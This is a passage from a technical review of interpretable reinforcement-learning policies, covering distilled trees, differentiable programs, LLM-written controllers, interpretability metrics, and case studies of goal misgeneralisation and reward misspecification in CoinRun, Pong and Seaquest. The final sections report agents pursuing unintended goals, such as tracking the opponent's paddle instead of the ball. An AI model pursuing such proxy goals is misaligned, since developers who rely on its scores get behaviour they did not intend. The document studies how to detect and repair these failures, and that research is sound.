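Other explanation methods have the same difficulty. Qian and colleagues also compute *Shapley values*, which divide a policy's output among its features. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and a feature's share is the average change in output when it is added. Since a network can't run with a feature missing, they average the network's output over the values that the missing features usually take given the observed values of the known ones.

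Let the output be +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", with an average of 0, and suppose that the network uses only the ball and the opponent is always level with it. In a state where the network chooses "up", adding the ball first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the opponent then adds nothing. Adding the opponent first also raises it from 0 to 1, because the opponent's height reveals the ball's. The opponent's share is therefore

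½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The method gives half the credit to an object that the network ignores. Filling in the missing features independently would avoid this, but it would create frames in which the ball and the opponent are far apart, which the network may never have seen. Qian and colleagues chose their version to avoid such states.

Recording more ordinary games won't help much either, since the two objects move together in all of them. Someone has to separate the objects and see which one the network follows. Even then, the result might not settle how the network chooses when they move together.

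### What the object list leaves out

A tree can test only the features it receives, and Kohler and colleagues point out that an object list may lack something the task requires. They mention the oxygen level in Seaquest and the maze walls in Ms Pacman, which some object detectors treat as background even though an agent needs them to navigate.

A missing feature handicaps a tree that plays the game, and it can mislead readers when the tree is a surrogate for the network. Suppose the network makes the submarine surface whenever oxygen is low, but the tree's inputs leave out the oxygen bar. The tree will instead test something that tends to accompany low oxygen, such as the submarine's depth or the number of enemies on the screen. A reader would then see a test on enemies where the network responded to oxygen, and nothing in the tree would show that a feature was missing.

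Even a complete list can lose information before the tree is built. Kohler and colleagues explain that when INTERPRETER masks the ladder positions in Kangaroo, the tree encodes them in its thresholds. A test of whether the player is to the right of some point may really check whether the player has reached a ladder, but the ladder no longer appears in the program. A reader with the game open beside the code can probably work this out. The program would also fail without warning if a designer moved the ladder.

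Kohler and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, which isn't possible outside a game. A robot needs a detector to find objects in camera images, and if the detector confuses a ball with a mark on the wall, the tree will apply its rules correctly to the wrong position. So even a deployed tree exactly describes only the step from the object list to the action.

### Training a program without a teacher

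If the problem with a surrogate is the network behind it, the obvious solution is to train the program without a network. Verma and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues distilled their programs because gradients don't pass through if-else rules. A *differentiable relaxation* lets gradients through by replacing each hard choice with a gradual one during training.

Hu and colleagues build on π-PRL, a relaxation that Qiu and Zhu published in 2022. The programs are chains of rules. A program is either a single action or a rule of the form "if *test* then *action*, else *program*". A test passes when a weighted sum of the features, φ(s), is greater than 0.

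First, it replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1:

σ(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ))

When φ is 2, the "if" branch gets a weight of 0.88 and the "else" branch gets 0.12. When φ is 0.1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the policy mixes the two branches almost evenly. A small change in φ now changes the action probabilities slightly, and the gradient shows which way to adjust the test.

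Second, the relaxation trains programs of every permitted length together. Each has a probability P, and the policy averages what they would do:

π(a | s) = Σ P(program) × π(a | s, program), summed over all the programs

This mixture can learn from rewards the same way a neural network does, but nobody could read it as a set of rules. In π-PRL, the developer converts it afterwards by keeping only the most probable program and making every test hard again. The resulting program can perform much worse than the mixture. For example, if a short program has a probability of 0.6 and a longer one that also contains the rule for picking up the key has 0.4, the conversion keeps the short program and loses the rule.

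Hu and colleagues derive how much return this costs:

change in return = m × (Q_keep − Q_lost) / (1 − γ), averaged over the states that the new policy visits

m is the probability of the discarded programs, and Q_keep and Q_lost are the average values of the actions that the kept and discarded programs would choose. If γ = 0.99, m = 0.4 and Q_keep is 0.05 lower than Q_lost in every state, the return falls by 2. With m = 0.01, it falls by 0.05.

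Their method, DiPRL, makes m small before the conversion. It adds a penalty for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = − Σ P(program) × log P(program)

The entropy H is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. Since m is provably never larger than H, pushing H towards 0 limits the loss. Applying the full penalty from the start would make training settle on a program before it had tried the alternatives. DiPRL therefore adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically and aims for a small positive entropy instead of zero.

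The following average scores come from three training runs. "Mixture" is π-PRL's relaxed policy, "converted" is the program extracted from it, and "retrained" is that program after further training:

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | Mixture | Converted | Retrained | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −173 | −179 | −172 | −111 |
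| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

In DoorKey, conversion halved the score of π-PRL's policy, and in the two robot tasks it turned a positive score into a large negative one. DiPRL avoided most of this loss but didn't always find the best policy, since the mixture in Ant CrossMaze scored higher than any program. On MountainCar, the distilled tree did better than DiPRL and about as well as the network, so a teacher is still useful when it performs well and a small tree can copy it. With only three runs, some averages are very uncertain. The retrained DoorKey score, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.39.

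The proof covers only the discarded programs. DiPRL's tests are still gradual at the end of training, and replacing them with hard ones can also change the actions, especially in states where φ is near 0. The scores in the table include this effect, so it was evidently small or harmless in these tasks.

### Trees that need no conversion

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids the conversion. It trains a decision tree with PPO, and the tree chooses its actions with hard tests on single features throughout training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that SYMPOL stores the tree as matrices that correspond to an ordinary decision tree at every point in training. A developer could therefore stop training at any time and print the current tree.

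The training algorithm uses a straight-through estimate. The tree acts on the hard answer, but the algorithm computes the gradient as though the answer had been gradual. The gradient is therefore approximate, whereas π-PRL and DiPRL have exact gradients for a policy that differs from the one they finally run.

SYMPOL's tests are also easier to read one at a time. DiPRL's program for cart-pole reaches the maximum score of 500 with one rule:

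```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    return LEFT
else:
    return RIGHT
```

A tree that tests one feature at a time would need many tests to approximate this boundary in steps. The rule is short, but its coefficients can't be compared directly because the four quantities have different units and ranges. The pole's angle has the largest coefficient, which seems sensible, but that alone doesn't show that the angle matters most.

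Weighted sums become harder to interpret when the features are more abstract. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, trained programs that decide which job a factory should process next. They also used no teacher. A local search alters the structure of the program, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose promising values to try next, tunes its numbers. The first rule of one program is:

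```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use "most work remaining"
```

LD measures how evenly work is spread over the machines, AM is the share of machines available, and AO is the share of operations available. JD and ST measure how evenly the remaining time is spread over jobs and operations. If all five equal 0.5, the sum is 0.235, and the factory gives priority to the job with the most work left. A supervisor could check this with a calculator and would recognise the priority rule, since factories already use it. It is much harder to explain why available machines should count against that rule and available operations in favour of it.

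A program trained directly, without a teacher network, has no network to misrepresent, but it may still learn the wrong thing. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent are closely correlated, so the program could still come to rely on either. Hu and colleagues also warn in *DiPRL* that people may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has checked how it behaves. And a new program doesn't help someone who needs to understand a network that is already in use.

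### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write the policy itself. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities, and asked for a Python function that returns an action. After each episode, the model received a record of what happened and revised the function. After 20 episodes, the researchers kept the version with the best score. The code chooses actions during the game without the language model, so it is the complete policy from the object list onwards.

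One revision in Pong shows how this works. An early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, stopped when it was within 8 pixels, and scored −8. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving too late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later:

predicted height = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity

If the ball is at height 100 and moving 3 pixels per step, the paddle now heads for 115. The new version also reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels, and it scored +18. Anyone who knows Pong can see why predicting the ball's position would help, but the two changes were made together, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

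On three of six Atari games (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby), the programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps. They scored lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The Pong program needed about 25,000 steps of play. The scores are medians over three runs of the best single episode in each run, so they may overstate the performance of programs whose results vary from game to game. Ahmed and colleagues didn't tell the model how the games work, but names such as "ball" and "player" probably allowed it to use information about them from its training data, so a task that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

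In Space Invaders, some revisions added a rule that estimates when an approaching bullet will hit the player and moves the ship out of the way. A reader can see exactly when this rule applies by reading the code, whereas Mott and colleagues had to infer their agent's "trip wire" for bullets from recordings of its attention.

The simulated robots are a less convincing case for readability. The language model writes only a set of features, such as the lean of the body or a regular rhythm. A random search then finds a matrix of weights, W, that converts them into joint forces:

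forces = W × features, limited to the permitted range

With 20 features and six joints, W would contain 120 numbers, and every force would depend on all 20 features. Each feature has a clear meaning, and the policy is a single layer of weights. Ahmed and colleagues report that in HalfCheetah the larger weights belong mainly to features of the robot's current state and the smaller ones to the rhythm. This summary of the controller is useful, but researchers produce the same kind of summary for neural networks.

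In the robot tasks, too, a score can hide what the controller does. The Humanoid controller earned a return of 473 but typically ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The game rewards every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, so the robot can earn quite a lot just by staying upright. In HalfCheetah, which has no such reward, the controller ran 213 metres.

### A readable program that stalls

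In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs that control a simulated steel mill. A hot slab passes repeatedly between rollers, and before each pass the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The best program from 52 searches scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple set of handwritten rules. It controlled the temperature much better than the rules did, but in 81 further cases it exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the rules. Siboni and colleagues didn't compare the programs with neural policies, so we can't tell from this result whether a network would have done better.

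The part of the program that chooses the reduction looks roughly like this when shortened:

```
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= largest_allowed:
    return remaining
if remaining < largest_allowed:
    cut = remaining / 2        # conservative: split into two passes
else:
    cut = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

The comment describes a cautious approach to the final thickness, but the line beside it never runs, because the program has already returned whenever the remaining thickness is positive and within the limit. Siboni and colleagues point this out themselves. A reader who relied on the comment would think the mill finishes in two careful passes, when it finishes in one. The comment is plausible but unfaithful, even though it is part of the policy it describes.

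A second fault is much harder to find by reading the program. Siboni and colleagues tested it on 42 cases outside the range it was developed for, and it never finished in five of them. In one, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The limit for that pass was 3.4 mm, so the program missed the finishing step by 0.000015 mm. It went to the last line, where the strain was 0.1 and the formula gave a cut of 0.5 mm. The mill ignores cuts of less than 1 mm, so the slab didn't change and the program made the same choice until the episode ended.

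Every step of this failure is simple arithmetic, and a person could work out the action at any moment. But to foresee the stall, the reader would have to combine a rounding error in one line with how the mill treats small cuts, which the program doesn't include. Simulatability applies to single actions, and this fault appears only when the program and the mill interact over several passes.

Reading becomes even less practical when there are many candidates. Siboni and colleagues had 174 programs to check, and they note that better ones tended to be longer, so they built an automatic audit that took about 0.05 seconds per program. A solver proved that none of the 174 ever removes more than the remaining thickness, exceeds the limit for a pass or specifies a negative cut. The program that stalls also passed, because it does nothing unsafe and none of the listed properties required progress.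 Siboni and colleagues give the missing property, which is that the program must cut at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm cut.

An early version of the audit reported proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that the cut never gets smaller when the slab is thicker. These proofs were invalid because the audit had failed to translate part of the programs' code and was checking a constant instead of the real cut. After Siboni and colleagues corrected this, the solver could not prove the property for any of the 174 programs, and random tests found 13 that violated it.

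## How interpretability has been measured

A person could work out any action of Siboni and colleagues' steel-mill program by hand and still not foresee that it would stall. So it isn't obvious what people must be able to do with a policy before it counts as interpretable, or how to measure interpretability. The most direct way is to give people the policy and test what they can do with it. This is expensive, so researchers often ask people for their opinion of the policy instead, or measure some property of its code.

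### Ratings of four Pong policies

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong program with policies from three other methods. INSIGHT's policy computes four long polynomials from the objects' positions in the last four states, then combines them into a score for each action. SCoBots' policy is a two-screen list of rules about distances, speeds and trajectories. NUDGE's policy has nine weighted logical rules, one of which favours "up" if the ball is above the player and moving right.

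Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four scales:

- **Explainability:** can they tell how much each property of the state matters for the decision?
- **Interpretability:** can they follow how the policy uses each property to select an action?
- **Trust:** can they check that it selects the correct action for the correct reasons?
- **Adjustment:** could they easily correct it if it behaved badly?

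INTERPRETER's program came first on all four. NUDGE came second, but its policy played worse. Kohler and colleagues present the scores in a chart and don't discuss how large the differences are.

The ratings are probably first impressions. The questionnaire asked participants to look at all four policies but told them they did "not have to carefully read them", only to understand the principle of each. A dozen lines of Python will look good to machine-learning practitioners next to two screens of rules, whether or not they could use either. Participants did not have to work out an action from any policy, so it is unknown whether those who rated the program highly could have followed it correctly.

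The questionnaire also gave INTERPRETER a small advantage. INTERPRETER's original program returns the joystick names RIGHT and LEFT, but the version shown to participants returned UP and DOWN. SCoBots' rules kept the joystick names, with a note explaining which way each one moves the paddle. Participants saw only one policy per method, all for Pong, so the study compares four particular policies rather than the methods in general. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and suggest repeating it with people outside machine learning.

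### Predicting what the agent will do

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tests with right and wrong answers. The participant sees a state and an explanation, and picks the agent's next action from a list. Harder versions ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent rates worst. The explanation can't mention the next action, since that would give the answer away. Researchers can also ask participants to identify the agent's goal, but this works less well for intermediate goals because there is no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal.

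People can prefer a format that is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a text, a modified text or a program. Those with the tree got about 1.1 more questions right than those with the basic text and about 1.3 more than those with the modified text. Yet participants preferred to use the text. If the researchers had only asked for ratings, as Kohler and colleagues did, they would probably have recommended the text, which people understood less well.

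The best format also depended on the reader. Participants with little experience of computer science scored about 2.2 points higher with the modified text than with the tree, and about 1.4 points higher than with the program. The program was rated less easy to use than every other format. INTERPRETER turns a tree into Python because code is easier to edit than a diagram. That may suit programmers, but other people may find the diagram easier.

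Two studies compared trees with neural networks. In one of them, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a tree, a decision list (a chain of if-else rules) and a small network. For each policy, participants traced five states to an action and then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished sooner with them. Silva and colleagues tested only ratings and time, so the study doesn't establish that people made fewer mistakes with the tree. They had also simplified the network by removing its nonlinear functions and rounding its weights to two values, which made the arithmetic much easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

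*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured how accurately participants could simulate policies for two driving tasks. Their answers were more accurate with a tree than with a network (p < .05). They also checked the tree faster and rated it more interpretable. A version of the tree written out as a paragraph did about as well as the diagram. Practice over three trials did not change the differences between the formats, perhaps because participants were getting tired.

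These results support the common belief that small trees are easier to simulate than networks, but a person can follow a rule without understanding it. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people states from Ms Pacman together with a distilled tree, and asked them to infer the tree's action in four trials. They recorded accuracy, response time and trust. But the tree tests unnamed features such as F₁₃, so a participant could get all four answers right without knowing what the agent was doing. Answers were also scored against the tree's action rather than the network's, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a participant could predict the network.

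Qian and colleagues tested only one kind of model, so there is nothing to compare its scores with. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) does compare its results with guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. Participants read logic programs extracted from neural policies for robots and chose between two answers, or said they weren't sure. Accuracy was above 50% for every program, but the paper describes the study as minimal and recommends more rigorous ones.

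A better design measures how much an explanation improves each person's predictions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run without knowing what pattern it followed, and predicted the next action. They then read an explanation, marked any errors they noticed in it, and predicted again. With the paper's method, which uses a language model, the odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. Even a fourfold increase in the odds would take someone from being right 50% of the time to 80%. The study found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those written by human experts, although that alone doesn't prove the two are equally good.

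### A question that is easy to answer for trees

Barceló and colleagues approached interpretability through computational complexity, considering how much work a computer needs to answer a question about a model rather than asking people. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether a LunarLander policy would push the craft downwards in any state where it is close to the ground.

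A computer can check a tree one leaf at a time. Suppose "close to the ground" means a height below 0.2, and two leaves return the downward action. The first applies only when the height is above 0.5, so the computer can rule it out. The second applies when the height is at most 0.3 and the tilt is above 0.4. A craft at height 0.1 with a tilt of 0.5 meets these conditions, so the tree can return the downward action close to the ground, and the engineer has an example of a dangerous state. A tree with 32 leaves needs at most 32 such checks, though each takes more algebra if the tree's tests compare two features.

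Unlike a tree, a neural network has no leaves to check one by one. In a ReLU network, a common type, each hidden unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 32 units allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Solvers can rule out many at once, but according to Kohler and colleagues' account of Barceló and colleagues, the computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

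Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to verify ReLU networks, using 500 random questions per task. They timed only the questions where the solver proved that no state of the kind asked about exists, since that is the answer an engineer hopes for. Verification took exponentially longer as the networks became larger and slower. They left out trees because verifying them requires different software, which would make the times incomparable. They object to Bastani and colleagues' comparison of verification times for trees and networks for the same reason.

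This kind of measure is useful to someone who wants a guarantee, but it has little to do with how easily a person can read the policy, since even VIPER's huge half-cheetah tree would do well on it.

### Running time

In the INTERPRETER paper, Kohler and colleagues used a simpler proxy for interpretability, the time a computer takes to choose an action. The idea is that a policy requiring more computation would also take a person longer to simulate. They report averages of 79 microseconds for the Python programs, 236 for trees in scikit-learn (a standard machine-learning library) and 466 for neural networks.

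The first figure appears to be a mistake. In the paper's table, the programs average about 7.9 microseconds across the 12 tasks, a tenth of the figure in the text. The scikit-learn trees average 236 microseconds, which matches the text.

The corrected figure makes the programs look even better, but it also reveals a problem with the measure. The programs are the scikit-learn trees rewritten as if-else statements, with the same tests and thresholds. They choose the same actions but run about 30 times faster, saving 228 microseconds. A person may well prefer the Python version, but not for its speed, since most of the difference must come from the software around the tests, which no reader has to simulate.

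Even when two policies run in the same software, their run times don't measure whether a reader can understand their tests, because a computer evaluates "gap > 2" as quickly as "F₇ > 2".

### Fifteen kinds of policy in plain Python

In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the software. They convert every policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another, without library calls or operations on whole arrays. They call this *unfolding*. Before unfolding, a linear policy for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, is a single call to a prediction function. Afterwards it looks like this, with clearer names than in the original:

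```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
stay  = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes the car right. At the same position with a velocity of −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes the car left. In both cases it pushes the car in the direction the car is already moving, which makes sense because the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

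They then measure the time per action, as a proxy for the work of simulating one decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. These measurements correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

The comparison covers 15 kinds of policy:

| Class | Versions |
|---|---|
| Linear policy | one |
| Tree with single-feature tests | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
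| Tree with oblique tests | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
| Neural network | 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 |

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies from existing expert networks on 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games with object-centric states. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. For the final comparison, they kept the best policy of each kind on each task and ran it for 100 new episodes on the same processor.

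Without unfolding, policies of the same class had almost the same measurements regardless of parameter count, because the surrounding library code hid the difference. After unfolding, trees were faster than networks, but a network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No policy class offered the best trade-off between return and interpretability on every task. By both measurements, a neural network had the best trade-off on LunarLander and a tree had the best on Pong. On Seaquest, no policy reached the score that counted as solving the game. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of both measurements. This is expected because a linear policy needs 8 multiplications for cart-pole (4 features × 2 actions) and 3,240 for Seaquest (180 × 18).

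Simpler policies didn't always get lower returns. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. On Pong, only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. The larger networks may also have been poor imitators, since all of them used the library's default training with 500 iterations.

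The result on trade-offs is a good reason not to assume that trees are always the best choice. It is less certain that the two measurements reflect human understanding. Kohler and colleagues argue that they do, because the running times agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than equations. When program size gave the opposite ranking, they noted that this agreed with Lipton's comparison of deep trees and compact networks. It is hard to see what result would have counted against the measurements. The user studies also concerned classification models, and nobody asked people to read the new policies.

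Measuring interpretability by size in bytes can favor code that is harder to read. Kohler and colleagues' version of the MountainCar program calls the position `s[0]` and the velocity `s[1]`. Replacing these with descriptive names would make the program longer, and therefore less interpretable by this measure.

### Pruning a tree after distillation

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use another simple measure, the number of leaves. They distil networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then remove parts of them step by step. Two of their methods look only at the tree and its training data: one limits the depth, and the other stops splitting groups in which nearly all states have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, also runs the policy:

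1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the change if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

After each successful change, any test whose two branches return the same action becomes a single leaf. This makes the tree smaller without affecting what it does.

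The minimum return in step 4 is

minimum = min(max(last − Δ, floor), original − Δ)

where "last" is the return after the previous change, "original" is the return of the unpruned tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step and "floor" is the lowest acceptable return. Suppose the original return is 200, Δ is 10 and the floor is 160. If the last return was 185, the next tree has to reach 175. If it was 165, the next tree has to reach 160. If pruning happened to raise the return to 215, the next tree would need only 190, so a lucky result doesn't block further changes.

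These are some of the steps for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves is 97% smaller than the original, and its return is still above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. But the trees with one more leaf and one fewer scored 194 and 168, and returns vary widely between episodes. The best-scoring small tree in a long series will tend to be a lucky one, so the 32-leaf tree needs to be tested on new episodes before its score can be trusted.

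The smaller tree reduces what a reader must consider far more for the whole policy, which has 32 endpoints instead of 1,024, than for a single decision, which would take five tests instead of ten if both trees were balanced. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be more readable than a smaller one and that only user studies can establish which measures match human understanding.

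Removing rarely visited nodes is also risky. Ringer and Tokic note that some of these nodes are crucial for the return. A branch for emergencies, for example, may hardly ever run, and their test of the return protects it only if an emergency occurs in the test episodes.

### Language models as judges

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models to score programs without human readers. Language models can consider the names in a program as well as its length. One model describes the program in ordinary language, and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. The score, called LINT, is the similarity between the original and rebuilt programs. The description of an easily understood program should contain enough information to rebuild it.

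They tested the score on programs they had *obfuscated*, or made harder to read without changing their behaviour. Assuming that obfuscated programs are less interpretable, the scores matched interpretability on both programming problems and policies. This is a reasonable first check, and a measure based on running time could easily fail it. But it shows only that the score can separate clear code from deliberately confusing code. Choosing between two policies that are both meant to be readable is harder, and the test didn't involve human readers.

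Two models may also succeed for the wrong reason. If the first model paraphrases every line, the second can rebuild the program even if neither has identified its purpose. If the program plays a famous game, the models may already have learned how to play it in training. For example, the first model might describe a Pong program as "moves the paddle towards the ball", and the second might then write the usual Pong program from memory. The score would be high if the original was close to the usual program, even if the description left out most of the original's details.

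INSIGHT asks a language model to explain its polynomials. Kohler and colleagues think these explanations are more likely to come from what the model already knows about the game than from an ability to understand polynomials. One way to check would be to reverse a rule, so that the paddle moves away from the ball, and see whether the explanation changes. Replacing the objects' names with neutral ones would also prevent the model from recognising the game, but it would remove information that human readers rely on.

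## Can a reader find and correct a wrong goal?

The main practical promise of readable policies is that a person who reads one should be able to notice and correct a goal the agent's developers didn't intend, but none of these measures tests this. Researchers have found and corrected such goals in a few Atari games, most clearly in Pong.

### Doing the wrong thing well

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could tell from the agent's score whether it had learned to collect the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the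 coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Even in the altered game, the score can be misleading, because an agent can collect the coin without looking for it. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent also kept running to the right when it missed the coin. It probably collected most coins only because they were on its way.

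More varied training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere. But developers will vary the coin's position only if they suspect that it matters. Tang and colleagues would not have discovered that their driving agent would cross to a fake lane if they hadn't thought of drawing one. A readable policy should help developers see what to suspect.

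### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, and a fixed set of functions computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree, which replaces it.

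When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one state in Pong, they saw that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then noticed that the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height with a small delay. They measured the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames while a random agent played 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. Kohler and colleagues cite this work but give the figure as 99.9%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

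Two features this closely correlated can replace each other in a tree, so the path didn't show what other agents were using. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents in two altered versions of Pong. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. In NoEnemy, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

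An agent might do badly in NoEnemy simply because a screen without an opponent is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy is a better test because every object stays visible, but the opponent's height stops matching the ball's just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that a PPO agent averaged 16.0 points in ordinary Pong and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, where random play scores −20.1. An agent trained on LazyEnemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game isn't harder to learn. Since a game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, −12.6 means that the first agent still won about eight points per game. It relied heavily on the opponent, but probably used other information too.

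Saliency maps of the neural agents had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible because a good player might watch the opponent to aim past it. The maps would look the same for an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

### Two ways to repair it

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list, and could also play NoEnemy. The new agents also had fewer features of other kinds, such as colours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent. Removing the opponent works because an agent can win Pong without watching it, by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. In a game where the agent needs information about the misleading object to play well, removing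 that object would handicap the agent.

Kohler and colleagues repaired INTERPRETER's Pong program by changing one condition:

```
before:  if Enemy.y > 0.25:   return RIGHT
after:   if Ball.y > 0.25:    return RIGHT
```

They report that the edited program, without retraining, plays ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer loses performance in LazyEnemy. After either repair, the policy never reads the opponent's position, so no rule can depend on the opponent.

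The edit keeps the program's ordinary behaviour when the opponent stops following the ball. Suppose the ball is in the opponent's half at height 0.1 and the agent's paddle is at 0.3. In ordinary Pong, the opponent will be close to 0.1 too, so both the original and edited programs return LEFT, which moves the paddle down. In LazyEnemy, the opponent may have stopped at 0.4. The original program would then return RIGHT and move the paddle up, while the edited one would still return LEFT.

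It doesn't explain that behaviour. If heights are measured from the top of the screen, the ball in this example is above the paddle, and the edited program still moves the paddle away from it. Kohler and colleagues could change the line to use the right object without knowing its purpose in the program.

The shortcut was also unusually easy to replace. The ball's height was already among the features and nearly equaled the opponent's, so even the threshold of 0.25 could stay the same. In CoinRun, an agent that had only learned to run right would need new rules for going back to a coin it had passed.

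### Divers, joeys and ski flags

In Seaquest, the manual tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for each diver saved. Agents therefore shoot sharks and rarely bring divers to the surface. This isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the agents pursue exactly what the reward asks for. The reward itself is wrong, at least by the manual's standard. Kohler and colleagues added two lines at the top of a 32-node program:

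```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return UP
```

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This is a very large effect for two lines of code, but the measure is lenient, since the goal in the manual is to save as many divers as possible. The reader also has to know what "diver_0" refers to. It presumably means a diver already on board, because otherwise the submarine would head for the surface before picking anyone up.

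Kohler and colleagues give no game score in their discussion of this edit, so its effect on the score is unclear. The code suggests that the edit would lose some points, because the rest of the program doesn't run whenever the new rule applies. The submarine neither shoots nor dodges on its way up, so it earns nothing from enemies and may collide with one. But surfacing also refills the oxygen, which could lengthen the game and make up some of the lost points. Running both versions and comparing their scores would show which effect is larger.

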